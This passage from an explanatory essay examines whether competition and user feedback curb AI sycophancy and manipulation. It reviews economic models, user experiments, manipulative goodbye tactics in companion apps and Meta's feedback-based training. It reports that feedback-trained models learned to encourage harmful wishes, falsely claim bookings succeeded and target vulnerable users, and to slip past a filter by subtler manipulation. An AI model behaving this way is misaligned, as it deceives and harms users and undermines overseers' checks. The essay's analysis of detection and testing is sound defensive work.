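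When prices can move freely, Dewatripont and Tirole find that the strength of competition has no effect on conduct. Suppose users would pay $3 a month more for an assistant that flatters them. A company that counts the harm to each user as a $2 loss will supply the flattery. One that counts it as a $4 loss will stay honest and charge $3 less. Stronger competition changes neither decision. It lets flattery win more customers, but it also lowers prices, so each customer is worth less to the company, and the two effects cancel out. This result holds only if a company's concern about harm grows in proportion to the number of people it serves.

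If prices are fixed, an honest firm cannot make up for its less appealing product by charging less, and competition then makes conduct worse. Dewatripont and Tirole illustrate this with two identical firms that each earn $10 per customer and have half the market. If both are honest and one begins to flatter, it takes every customer and gains $5 for each person in the market. Both can stay honest only if each values the harm avoided at $5 a person or more. With ten firms, the figure rises to $9. Once a rival flatters, a firm that refuses loses all its customers to the rival and so protects nobody. If every firm flatters, then, none gains by stopping, however much it cares about the harm.

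Dewatripont and Tirole mention apps as a market where prices are often fixed in practice, and an assistant that is already free cannot easily become cheaper. They add that even where prices can change, intense competition can force the most scrupulous firms to lower their standards, because their preferred conduct would lose them money.

Fixed prices have the opposite effect if customers dislike the bad conduct, because firms then compete by behaving better. This may be true of flattery that people recognise. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants liked the more sycophantic chatbot less, so companies competing for them would have reason to reduce the flattery. The pessimistic result applies to subtler manipulation that makes the product more appealing. Dewatripont and Tirole mostly assume that customers can see what the firm is doing, as an opioid patient can, but they note that a firm can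 also raise demand by overstating quality to gullible buyers.

### Second opinions and private conversations

These models depict a newspaper, a mechanic or a seller of goods, all of which differ from an assistant. A user can consult several assistants, while each motorist in the mechanic model has only one mechanic. This should help, because Gentzkow and Shapiro find that independent competitors reduce slant by reporting the truth when a rival has not. They also studied local television coverage of the 2000 US presidential election in 58 markets. Where one more station carried local news, speaking time was split more evenly between George W. Bush and Al Gore, by about a third of a standard deviation. This correlation held after they controlled for region, population and income, but it does not show that competition caused the more even split, and equal time is only a rough measure of honesty.

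Second opinions help only if they are independent. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, adding more outlets under a single owner does not reduce slant, since they all confirm the first report. Separate AI companies have different owners, but their assistants may err in the same direction if they all learn from ratings by people who like agreement. Suppose the café owner asks two assistants and both call her plan good. If she treats them as independent advisers like those described above, her confidence rises from 80 to about 97 per cent. But her confidence should barely change if both would have praised almost any plan. She may also not ask a second assistant, since people who are already sure have little reason to check.

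A private conversation also removes a restraint that newspapers face. Gentzkow and Shapiro show that a newspaper with equal numbers of readers on both sides of a question will report honestly, because any slant that pleases one half offends the other. An assistant can tell a husband that his wife is unreasonable and tell her the same about him, without either seeing the other's conversation.

The mechanic's story seems too pessimistic for assistants. Ely and Välimäki found that the loss can be avoided when all parties have long-run objectives, and many users return to the same assistant every day. Ely and colleagues also found that the result typically does not hold when customers can fully observe the expert's course of action, though they did not prove this for every case. Motorists see the repair but not what the mechanic would have done with a different car, whereas anyone can give an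 assistant a good plan and then a bad one and compare the replies, as the Reddit user with the deliberately weak business ideas did. This works best for short, standard questions. It is much harder to reproduce a reply that depends on months of earlier conversation, in which the assistant may have learned what a particular user hopes to hear.

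## Whether users notice flattery and manipulation, and whether they prefer them

Two large experiments tested how people respond to chatbots that agree with them, and the two teams drew different conclusions about the market. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues found that people prefer sycophantic advice. The researchers doubt that market forces alone will reduce it. Conlon and Schwardmann, whose participants slightly disliked extra sycophancy, see little sign that the market will make advice more harmful.

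### Advice about quarrels

Cheng and colleagues first measured how often assistants approve of what users do. They gave 11 language models 3,027 requests for personal advice and 6,560 statements about harmful actions, such as forging a former supervisor's signature. They also gave them 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and other members vote on whether the poster was in the wrong. In all the chosen posts, the vote had gone against the poster.

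The models took the author's side in 51 per cent of these posts and endorsed 47 per cent of the harmful actions, counting only replies that took a clear position. On requests for advice, human advisers endorsed 39 per cent of the actions, and the paper reports that the models' rate was 48 per cent higher. The headline result, that models affirm users 49 per cent more often than people do, is close to the average of 51, 47 and 48, so it seems to be a gap in percentage points. Its size depends on the cases chosen. For example, the human rate for the forum posts was zero because the researchers had left out every post that the voters approved. The models in the study, which included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, are no longer the newest.

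The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being in a quarrel from the forum and read a reply that either took their side or said they were in the wrong. In the third, 800 people recalled a quarrel of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. An earlier version of the paper with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), reported two of these experiments, and the published version added a test of whether it matters if people think a human wrote the reply.

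People whose chatbot took their side in a real quarrel rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale than people whose chatbot criticised them. They were also about 10 per cent less willing to apologise or make amends. The effects were larger for imagined quarrels, where willingness to make amends was 21 to 28 per cent lower. When participants wrote a message to the other person in the quarrel, 75 per cent of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had read approval.

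Participants nevertheless rated the approving replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality. In the two experiments for which the paper gives percentages, they trusted the approving chatbot's competence and integrity 6 to 9 per cent more, and said they were 13 per cent more likely to use it again. The experiments cannot show whether people took agreement as a sign of competence or enjoyed being told they were right.

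Few participants seem to have noticed the bias. Many called the approving chatbot "objective", "fair" or "honest", and Cheng and colleagues reported in the earlier version that participants described both chatbots this way about equally often. People who thought their adviser more objective were also more strongly influenced by it. Telling participants that an AI had written the reply lowered their trust in it but did not weaken its effect on their judgement. Such a label identifies the adviser as an AI but doesn't reveal that it would have taken the user's side whatever she had done.

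### Advice about decisions

Conlon and Schwardmann gave each participant 10 of 30 tasks, such as sharing $3 with a stranger, investing money, forecasting a company's earnings or working out a tax bill. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then made some decisions without help and others after talking for about three minutes with either an ordinary chatbot or one instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning. The tasks without a chatbot show what people would have chosen on their own, a comparison that Cheng and colleagues' experiments lack.

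People who lean towards giving a stranger a lot of money usually end up giving more than people who lean towards keeping it. If a chatbot merely encouraged people in whatever they were leaning towards, this gap should widen. Without a chatbot, the gap was about 1.03 standard deviations. Talking to the ordinary chatbot narrowed it by 0.22 standard deviations, or roughly a fifth. Of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82 per cent had expected the gap to widen.

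In tasks with a right answer, people who had talked to the ordinary chatbot made errors about 0.12 standard deviations smaller. Conlon and Schwardmann think it helped because, although 62 per cent of the points it raised supported the participants' leaning, the rest included some that participants had overlooked.

With the more sycophantic chatbot, the supporting share rose to 77 per cent, and the gap between the two groups was about as wide as with no chatbot. The extra flattery seems to have cancelled out the benefit of the advice without making choices more extreme. The more sycophantic chatbot made people more certain of their decisions than the ordinary one did but improved their accuracy less, although the difference in accuracy was not always statistically clear. Users who judged the advice by how confident they felt would have been wrong about which chatbot had helped them more.

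Participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot only slightly lower, by 0.07 points for usefulness and 0.03 points for enjoyment on five-point scales. The share who wanted the same chatbot again, about 65 per cent overall, was 1.5 percentage points lower. The underlying model mattered much more. People who talked to GPT-5.2 instead of the older GPT-4o rated the conversation 0.18 points more useful, and the share who wanted the same chatbot again was more than 5 percentage points higher. A company that released a more flattering assistant together with a better model could therefore see its ratings rise, and the small drop in ratings from flattery would be hard to detect.

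In the survey of 54 other models, every model raised more considerations for the user's leaning than against it, although about two-thirds were less sycophantic than the ordinary chatbot in the experiment. The trend is more reassuring because the slight rise in sycophancy since 2024 is too small to distinguish from chance, and at that rate models would take about ten years to become as sycophantic as the flattering version. These figures come from first replies to the 30 tasks, so they don't show whether assistants have become more willing to take a user's side in a quarrel.

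Participants were also less likely to want a chatbot's help with moral tasks, and more likely to want it with tasks that have a right answer. People may behave differently outside the laboratory. Cheng and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of American adults under 30 said they had asked AI for relationship advice, which is among the subjects on which flattery is hardest to check.

### Why the two experiments disagree

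The table compares Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment with the live conversations in Cheng and colleagues' study, which are closest to ordinary use.

| | Cheng and colleagues | Conlon and Schwardmann |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | A real quarrel | 30 decision tasks |
| Chatbots compared | One that approves and one that disapproves | An ordinary one and a more sycophantic one |
| Comparison without a chatbot | No | Yes |
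| Each person's experience | One chatbot, eight rounds | Several short conversations with both types |
| Effect measured | Sense of being right and willingness to make amends | Choices, many of them for real money |
| Chatbot people preferred | The approving one | The ordinary one, slightly |

Much of the disagreement about preference probably comes from which chatbots the studies compared. Cheng and colleagues compared a chatbot that endorsed users about as often as commercial assistants do with one told to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Conlon and Schwardmann compared the usual level of approval with even more approval.

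Both results could be correct. Suppose people would rate a chatbot that always condemns them 4 out of 7, an ordinary one 5 and a gushing one 4.9. The first experiment would find that people like approval, and the second that they dislike it. Neither experiment tested a chatbot that was kind but franker than the ones people now use, so neither shows whether a company would lose customers by offering one.

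Cheng and colleagues' study lacked a comparison group that talked to no one, which makes it harder to say how much harm approval did. The approving chatbot may have made people feel more justified, or the disapproving one may have talked them out of a reasonable view, and nobody had established who was at fault in the real quarrels. The researchers considered neutral replies but found that people often took them as approval. That is a good reason not to treat neutral replies as a control, but it does not remove the need for the missing group.

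The subject of the conversations probably matters too. A chatbot can teach a user how a tax bill works, but in a quarrel it usually has only the user's account. Cheng and colleagues found that the approving replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may be what the user most needs to hear. Conlon and Schwardmann found no difference in effect between moral tasks and the rest, but sharing $3 with a stranger is unlikely to threaten anyone's self-image as much as a quarrel with a sister, and the two researchers accept that flattery could have stronger effects on subjects closer to a person's identity.

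Their participants may also have found flattery easier to notice because they talked to several chatbots and knew that the style could vary, while participants in the quarrel study talked to only one. An experiment could help separate these explanations by giving people with real quarrels an ordinary, franker or more flattering chatbot, or none, and questioning them again a month later.

### How users catch flattery

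Comparing answers is also one of the main ways users catch flattery. In their Reddit study, Noshin and colleagues found that some users put the same question to another assistant, while others pretended to be somebody else or reworded the question to see whether the answer changed. One user reported that an assistant leaned towards allergy when asked whether bananas might be causing one, but gave a balanced reply to a neutral question about the benefits and drawbacks of bananas.

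These tests take effort. Excessive praise, such as an opening line that called a routine question "beautiful", was the easiest sign to spot. Unwarranted agreement in the body of a reply is harder to recognise.

Many of the users who noticed flattery disliked it, but others valued it. Noshin and colleagues estimated that 9.5 per cent of the discussions expressed negative feelings about sycophancy or related behaviour, and 10 per cent positive ones. These similar figures are weak evidence about users in general, because the posts are not a representative sample and the estimates relied on lists of emotional words, which can easily misread sarcasm. The posts do show that some people who notice an assistant's agreeable manner want to keep it, especially people who are lonely or in distress. One contributor who worked in mental health defended the encouragement GPT-4o gave. Users later protested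 against that model's removal from ChatGPT.

About 8 per cent of the discussions were about instructions that users had written to make ChatGPT less agreeable. Such instructions may help the people who write them, but they weaken market correction, because dissatisfied users who fix the problem for themselves remain customers and everyone else still gets the flattering version.

### Being asked to stay

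Companion apps, which offer conversation with an artificial friend or partner, provide a clearer test of manipulation than flattery does. Many earn more the longer people use them. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined what these apps do when a user says goodbye. They had a language model play the user in short conversations on six apps and then say goodbye, and they collected 200 replies from each app.

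On five of the apps, 37 per cent of the replies were manipulative attempts to keep the user there. The rate was 59 per cent on PolyBuzz, 31 per cent on Replika and 13.5 per cent on Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, sent no such replies. Its maker is a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose, and the app focuses on well-being. Competition for the same kind of customer has therefore not forced every app to behave the same way, although six apps are too few to show that the maker's purpose explains the difference.

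The researchers then tested five of the tactics on 1,161 people. Each person talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes and said goodbye. The chatbot replied with either a polite farewell or one of the manipulative messages, and the person could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange on an imaginary app and rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they would be to stop using it and to criticise it to others.

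| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Extra seconds spent | Intention to quit | Intention to criticise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral or polite farewell | 0.2 | 16 | 46 | 35 |
| Hint of something more to say | 3.6 | 98 | 43 | 36 |
| Pretending to hold the user back | 1.6 | 63 | 74 | 67 |
| Demanding an answer | 1.5 | 55 | 60 | 52 |
| Complaining that it is too soon | 1.0 | 43 | 48 | 39 |
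| Saying it needs the user | 0.9 | 42 | 70 | 62 |

The hint was the most effective tactic and did the company no measurable harm. The chatbot wrote "before you go, I want to say one more thing", and people stayed to find out what it was, not because they were enjoying themselves. In a further experiment, people who received the hint reported much more curiosity than those who received a polite farewell, but about the same enjoyment. The tactic worked as well after 5 minutes of conversation as after 15, so it did not need a close relationship.

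Forceful replies had the opposite commercial effect. The chatbot that pretended to grab the user's arm provoked the most hostile responses, and a third of the people who wrote back objected. The chatbot that said it needed the user also angered people. But anger increased the number of messages too, because people wrote back to complain or correct the chatbot. On an engagement metric that counted messages, this anger would look like success. Many others replied out of politeness, and three-quarters of those who sent another message repeated that they were leaving.

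Participants rated all five manipulative replies, including the hint, as significantly more manipulative than the neutral farewell, although De Freitas and colleagues suggest that such tactics may escape notice. Yet participants were no more inclined to quit or complain after the hint than after the neutral farewell. Market correction fails here because the harm seems too small to act on, even though users can see the manipulation and know which product is responsible. This suggests that detection alone would not be enough.

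However, the evidence on quitting is weaker than the evidence on staying. Readers judged one exchange on a fictional app, and a user who met the same trick every evening might eventually tire of it. She could also leave out of irritation without recalling any particular goodbye, which would be hard to detect in a short experiment.

### Ratings in real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used an automated tool that protects users' privacy to analyse 1.5 million real conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude. They looked for what they call disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation will distort a person's picture of reality, lead her to adopt values that are not her own, or lead her to act against her values.

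Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health. In some cases, an assistant confirmed elaborate stories of persecution. In others, it called a person it knew only from the user's account "toxic" or "narcissistic", or wrote complete romantic messages that users appeared to send unchanged.

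In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk had an above-average share of thumbs-up ratings for each of the three kinds of risk. This matters because the ratings came from people using a real product for their own purposes, and because firms can use such ratings in training. It also fits Cheng and colleagues' finding that people prefer approving advice.

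But the ratings do not prove that people liked the harmful part of a conversation. Users who discuss their relationships may give a thumbs-up more readily than users who want code fixed, and only some people rate conversations at all. The researchers could also seldom see what users did next, so a high-risk conversation may not have led to harm. Nor does every such conversation involve manipulation. A person who asks for a complete script and gets one has handed over a decision, but nobody has necessarily exploited a weakness.

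In a few conversations, users who had sent messages drafted by the assistant came back with regrets, saying "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their own intuition. These users had at least connected the harm with the assistant's words. A thumbs-up given when the draft arrived would have come too early to reflect their regret.

Sharma and colleagues also found that, among conversations that users rated, those with moderate or severe risk became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. They do not know why, but different users may have started to leave ratings, or people may have begun to trust assistants with more personal matters. The rise does not contradict Conlon and Schwardmann's finding of no clear trend in sycophancy, because a model can stay equally sycophantic while people bring it more of the subjects where sycophancy is harmful.

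### Why a warning may not be enough

Warning users who do not recognise flattery may not be enough to protect them. *Sycophantic chatbots cause delusional spiraling, even in ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner, Ragan-Kelley and Tenenbaum, 2026), which Conlon and Schwardmann cite, challenges this remedy. An ideal Bayesian revises her beliefs exactly as the rules of probability require. If even she can spiral into a false belief, careless reasoning cannot be the whole problem. The example below shows how a rational user who has been warned can still go wrong, though it is not the paper's model.

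Suppose a user is 60 per cent sure that a colleague is spreading rumours about her. She describes incidents to an assistant one at a time and asks what each suggests. If her suspicion is true, an honest assistant will say that about 7 in 10 incidents support it, compared with about 3 in 10 if it is false. She knows that one assistant in ten is a flatterer, which will say that 7 in 10 incidents support her suspicion either way.

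After a long conversation, about 7 in 10 replies have supported her suspicion. Of 1,000 users in her position, 600 have a suspicion that is true, and all of them see 7 supportive replies in 10. The suspicion is false for the other 400. Of these, 360 have an honest assistant, see only 3 supportive replies in 10 and learn that they were wrong. The remaining 40 have a flatterer and see 7 in 10. A user who sees 7 in 10 should therefore put the probability that her suspicion is true at 600/640, or about 94 per cent.

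That conclusion is correct for the group, but 40 people are now almost certain of something false. They reasoned correctly, and talking to the same assistant for longer will not help them. The warning helps somewhat, because a user who had never heard of flatterers would have become practically certain. But a user who had been told, correctly, that half of all assistants flatter would still have become more confident, going from 60 to 75 per cent. If she then treats the colleague's malice as a fact and asks what else it explains, the same process can begin again with a wilder suspicion.

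The example depends on strong assumptions. The flatterer has to raise a realistic number of objections, because the user would soon notice if it agreed every time. She has to rely on that assistant alone, since another colleague or an honest assistant could expose the error. She also needs a reason to trust most assistants, because a warning that all of them flatter would leave her belief at 60 per cent. A warning therefore works best if it leads people to look for independent evidence. If it only leads them to discount what they hear, they can still end up confidently wrong.

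### What users punish and what they reward

Users most reliably object to behaviour that gets in their way. They complain about compliments that delay an answer, and they say they would abandon an AI companion that is clingy or won't let them leave. They also mark down excessive encouragement when they are trying to solve a problem, but the penalty is so small that a slightly better model would outweigh it several times over.

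Users reward replies that tell them they were right in a quarrel. The evidence for this is good for immediate ratings and trust but weaker for long-term loyalty, because Cheng and colleagues asked people whether they would return and did not observe whether they did. The thumbs-up ratings at Anthropic suggest that the preference extends to real products. Some distressed people also want reassurance, and they may be right to want it, so a company cannot assume that every well-rated comforting reply is a fault.

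Hinting that there is more to say works differently, through curiosity. People don't report enjoying the hint, but they stay to hear more and don't hold it against the company. A firm that tracked only usage and complaints would count the feature as a success. For this tactic, and for approval in a quarrel, customers either put no pressure on the firm or encourage it to keep the behaviour.

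## How user feedback and product tests miss harm to satisfied users

When the café owner clicks thumbs-up, the firm learns that she liked a reply, but not why, whether it was accurate or what she did next. The firm then uses clicks like hers to train the model and to decide whether to release it, losing more information at each stage.

### From the click to the launch decision

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained its assistant on the heart emojis that users can attach to replies. Only about one reply in a thousand gets a heart. Users tend to give hearts when bonding with the assistant, asking for recommendations or getting help with personal writing, and often to end a conversation warmly. These hearts are therefore weak evidence about people who click nothing, including any whom a reply misled.

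Meta chose hearts partly because people who give them tend to stay. Users who hearted a share of replies 10 percentage points higher on their first day had 8 per cent higher odds of being active 8 to 14 days later. Contented people may both give more hearts and stay longer, so this correlation does not show that the replies kept them. Two weeks is also too short to detect slower harms, such as the failure of a user's new café.

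Engineers then trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict how likely a reply is to get a heart. Given one reply that had received a heart and one that had not, it scored the one with the heart higher about 85 per cent of the time. But it was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones. Users gave hearts to answers they thought were correct, and a person who can't tell a right answer from a wrong one may reward both.

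Meta combined this score with rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live A/B test, the version trained most heavily on hearts received 28 per cent more of them, but a model trained on annotators' judgements scored it 16 per cent lower on helpfulness. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where users can rarely check the advice they get.

The engineers did notice one fault. The model had learned to say goodbye too often, sometimes in the middle of a conversation, because users often react to farewells with a heart. Anyone reading a transcript can see that fault, but unearned encouragement is harder to spot because it looks like good service.

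*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta tested the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. At the launch stage, Meta gave each version to about 10 per cent of traffic for seven days, then compared how many people used the characters and how much those people used them. The second measure leaves out anyone who has stopped chatting, and the first registers their absence only if they left within the week. Both are averages over all users, so neither shows which users account for a gain.

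These tests caught one bad version. The reward model scored its replies higher in 71 per cent of comparisons on user conversations, yet people used it slightly less intensively than the previous version. It had learned to score well without pleasing users. A version that pleased users while harming them would have raised the usage figures and passed.

Nie and colleagues at Meta found that models trained on thumbs-up clicks favoured flattery, because people often click at the end of a conversation, when pleasantries are common. They judged these models unsuitable as a direct reward and used them only to help choose training examples. Their main reward came from trained annotators, who ranked replies by how engaging they were. Annotators are less likely to reward a farewell by accident, but they don't experience the effects of the advice on users' lives.

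### An experiment with simulated users

Meta's reports don't show whether training on approval produces manipulation. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model already trained to be safe, and used other language models to play the users and rate the replies. In each of four settings, they trained the assistant after every round of conversations towards well-rated replies and away from badly rated ones.

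| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the assistant learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | Encourage the wish |
| Booking a trip with a tool that fails | Not mentioning the failure | Claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice about a risky first step, such as smoking | A pleasant experience after taking the step | Leave out the drawbacks |
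| Political questions | Agreement | Endorse even extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Every simulated user in these first runs rewarded it, which is unrealistic, especially for the therapy setting. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated that setting with a vulnerable minority, whose background notes described them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the assistant learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It also learned to target users when the notes did not call anyone gullible, so it needed only some clue to how a user would rate its responses.

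Training teaches the assistant to encourage the vulnerable 2 per cent of users and be frank with the other 98 per cent because this earns the most approval. Treating everyone the same way would lose good ratings from one group or the other. This split also makes the problem harder to detect. The trained models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, and when 2 per cent of users were vulnerable there was no difference.

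Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to three-quarters of the training data, did little to reduce the harm but improved the models' scores on the standard tests. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations before training often helped. In the booking setting, however, the filter caught lies about bookings but missed subtler manipulation, so the assistant stopped lying and instead learned to discourage users from booking at all, for example by raising doubts about the weather.

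### How far the simulation can be trusted

Williams and colleagues wrote the instructions that made some simulated users reward harmful replies. Their experiment is good evidence that a model will learn through training to find and exploit such people if they exist, but it can't show how many exist or how reliably they would reward those replies. They argue that a small minority is plausible, because people like validation and may rate advice before its harm appears.

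Real feedback is also much sparser. If 2 per cent of the people who gave hearts were vulnerable, they would account for about 2,000 of the 100,000 replies with hearts in Meta's training data. Nobody has shown whether that is enough for a model to learn to target them. Firms also mix approval with other rewards, as Meta did. On the other hand, the experiment used a small model, simple training and conversations of one or two exchanges. Larger models from another family, Gemma-2, also learned harmful behaviour. Training on conversations of up to ten exchanges was unstable and did not noticeably increase the harm, though the researchers expect better methods to make manipulation more effective.

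Later studies of real products support parts of this account. Meta's gains in hearts were largest in emotional conversations, and in Anthropic's records of Claude, conversations with a higher risk of disempowerment received more thumbs-up ratings than average. Neither study compared vulnerable users with other users, so the evidence for the most worrying result, the targeting of a minority, still comes from simulations.

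### Whether people's preferences are to blame

Williams and colleagues built a preference for harmful replies into their simulated users. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) examined whether real raters have a similar preference, using 15,000 pairs of replies that Anthropic had collected to train its models. A language model described how the replies in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and the researchers calculated which features predicted people's choices. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the best predictors, although people also favoured truthful replies. No single feature changed the chance that people would prefer a reply by more than about 6 percentage points.

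In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) re-examined whether people prefer agreeable replies. Because agreement is often right, they first judged whether the user's claim deserved it. In the Anthropic collection, people chose the more agreeable reply 35.5 per cent of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9 per cent of the time; the rest were ties. The gap was 8.6 points in votes by visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, and only 1.5 points in a survey of people from five countries. Much of the preference for agreement involved claims that were correct.

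This weakens the simple explanation that people teach models to flatter them. But when users made unfounded claims about morals or personal relationships, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while people in the five-country survey slightly preferred the less agreeable one. The Arena result is more worrying where quarrels are concerned, because its voters were choosing answers to their own questions, as product users do.

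Changing the raters would not remove the problem entirely. Many firms also use language models to score replies against written criteria. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write criteria for "supportiveness", and these rewarded replies that validated the user's views and penalised those that challenged them. A small model trained on 20 such sets of criteria agreed inappropriately about 3 points more often than when trained on criteria that stressed the opposite values. The researchers deliberately picked values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values had mixed results.

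Information about the user had a larger effect. Placing a short profile of the user before her question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 points across 14 models, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Even without a profile, the models agreed inappropriately with 34 per cent of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14 per cent from those who seemed open to it. The profiles and messages were artificial, but the results show that models already adjust their candour to what they infer about a person.

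### Warmth and the errors that benchmarks miss

Training on hearts also made Meta's assistant more cheerful, and a warmer tone can reduce accuracy. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) had the AI replies in 1,617 real conversations rewritten in a warmer style with the same content. They trained five models on the rewritten conversations and asked them questions with known answers.

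On average, the warm models had error rates about 7 percentage points higher than the originals, and nearly 9 points higher on medical questions. The gap was about 12 points when the user mentioned being sad and 11 points when the user stated a false belief. Two models that the researchers trained on a colder version of the same conversations were about as accurate as the originals or better, which suggests that the warmth, not the extra training, caused the additional errors.

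Standard benchmarks missed almost all of this. The warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model did worse on general knowledge, and they refused harmful requests at similar rates. A firm that relied on these benchmarks and on users' ratings could release a warmer model without noticing the errors. The study didn't test whether people preferred the warm models, and training on rewritten conversations differs from Meta's training, so the study doesn't show that Meta's assistant lost accuracy in the same way.

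### Why an A/B test can favour the harmful version

Suppose a new version of a product differs from the old one only in that it manipulates the 2 per cent of users who are vulnerable. Their approval rises from 60 to 90 per cent, which raises overall approval by 0.6 percentage points. Some months later, some of them recognise the harm and leave. This lowers the group's retention, the share still using the product, from 80 to 60 per cent, and overall retention by 0.4 points.

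The table shows how many people each version needs for the test to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, if everyone gives a rating.

| Measure | Old version | New version | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval, all users | 60% | 60.6% | about 105,000 |
| Retention, all users | 80% | 79.6% | about 160,000 |
| Retention, vulnerable users only | 80% | 60% | about 80 |

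A company with millions of users can easily find 160,000 people for each group, so a large firm's difficulty is mostly running the test for long enough. After seven days, approval has risen and nobody has left, so the manipulative version looks better. A longer test could still mislead if the update also contained a real improvement. If better coding help raised everyone's retention by 1 point, overall retention would still rise by 0.6 points despite the losses from manipulation, and managers would consider the update a success.

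The illustration also assumes that harmed users eventually leave. If manipulation makes them more dependent on the assistant, retention could rise, and then even a test that ran for years would favour the new version.

### Longer tests and later ratings

One remedy is a long-run holdout, in which the firm keeps a random group on the old version for months after everyone else has moved to the new one. If millions of people use the new version, a holdout of about 80,000 is enough to detect the 0.4-point loss. The café owner can't tell whether the assistant's encouragement or a bad winter ruined her, but the firm can compare the two randomly chosen groups. If more people leave the product in one group than in the other, the version they used is almost certainly the cause.

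Users in a holdout group go without improvements, and a firm that releases a new model every month would learn the combined effect of many changes but not which one caused the harm. Retention also doesn't measure losses outside the product, such as savings or friendships, so the firm would have to ask users about them.

Firms could also ask for ratings later, which would have let the Claude users who regretted sending its drafts say so. But people who leave do not answer surveys. Suppose 100 people follow bad advice, 40 come to regret it and 30 of those cancel. A survey of the remaining 70 finds only 10 with regrets, or 14 per cent instead of 40, so the firm has to question former users too. Ratings collected after a month would also be too early for someone whose café fails in its second year.

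Ratings collected later are safer for checking a model than for training it. Training a model to satisfy users a month later rewards better advice, but it also rewards keeping them from finding out that the advice was bad.

Separate results for vulnerable users would help most, as the table's last row shows. The firm needn't identify them exactly. If it could pick out 10 per cent of users who included all the vulnerable ones, retention in that group would fall from 80 to 76 per cent, and about 1,700 of its members on each version would be enough to detect the drop. Meta already compares hearts by type of conversation, and a firm could do the same for conversations in which users mention sadness, where Ibrahim and colleagues found the largest errors. But such a label is sensitive, and using it in training would make targeting easier. Keeping it out of training would not prevent targeting,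 because the simulated assistant in Williams and colleagues' experiment learned to pick out vulnerable users from other clues.

### Detecting sycophancy automatically

A firm could also look for sycophancy directly instead of waiting for its effects. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy*, tested programs that try to recognise it from a reply alone. They asked 17 models whether each of 600 everyday choices was good or bad, repeated each question 30 times, and kept those on which a model gave the same verdict at least 80 per cent of the time. Then they asked again as a user who preferred the opposite, and counted a change of verdict as sycophancy. Verdicts changed in 5 per cent of cases for Gemini 3 Flash, the lowest share, and 56 per cent for Mistral 7B, the highest.

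Given one sycophantic and one honest reply, the best detector scored the sycophantic one higher about 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Detectors did worse on unfamiliar models. One design's score fell from 67 per cent on the model family that supplied its training data to 60 per cent on others.

Training on several model families at once helped. The strongest method reached 87 per cent on an open model family left out of its training, but 79 per cent when trained on open models, which anyone can download, and tested on OpenAI's closed ones. The second test is closer to real use, because outsiders can experiment freely on open models while most people talk to closed ones. On GPT-5.6 Luna, a recent OpenAI model, the basic detectors did little better than chance.

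A detector of this quality would be a poor way to warn users. With a score of 79 per cent, it might catch roughly 70 per cent of sycophantic replies and wrongly flag 30 per cent of the rest. If 5 per cent of replies were sycophantic, it would raise 35 correct alarms and 285 false ones for every 1,000 replies.

The detector could be more useful for comparing versions before a launch. If sycophancy doubled from 5 to 10 per cent, the share of flagged replies would rise from 32 to 34 per cent, and checking about 9,000 replies from each version would usually be enough to detect the change. But the comparison is fair only if the detector works equally well on both versions, which is doubtful because it is weak on unfamiliar models.

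Detectors are more accurate when they have the user's message. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' grader, which first assesses the user's claim and then the reply, agreed with human judges on 275 of 299 examples (92 per cent). Firms hold both sides of each conversation, so they could use such a grader. It would still struggle with a café plan if its only information came from the owner's hopeful description. Jiang and colleagues' detectors check only for changes of verdict, so they would miss praise or emotional validation that left the verdict unchanged.

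A firm that finds a good detector may want to use it as a reward or a filter in training. The booking experiment is a reason to keep at least one detector out of training, since a model trained to pass a detector may only have learned to manipulate in ways the detector misses.

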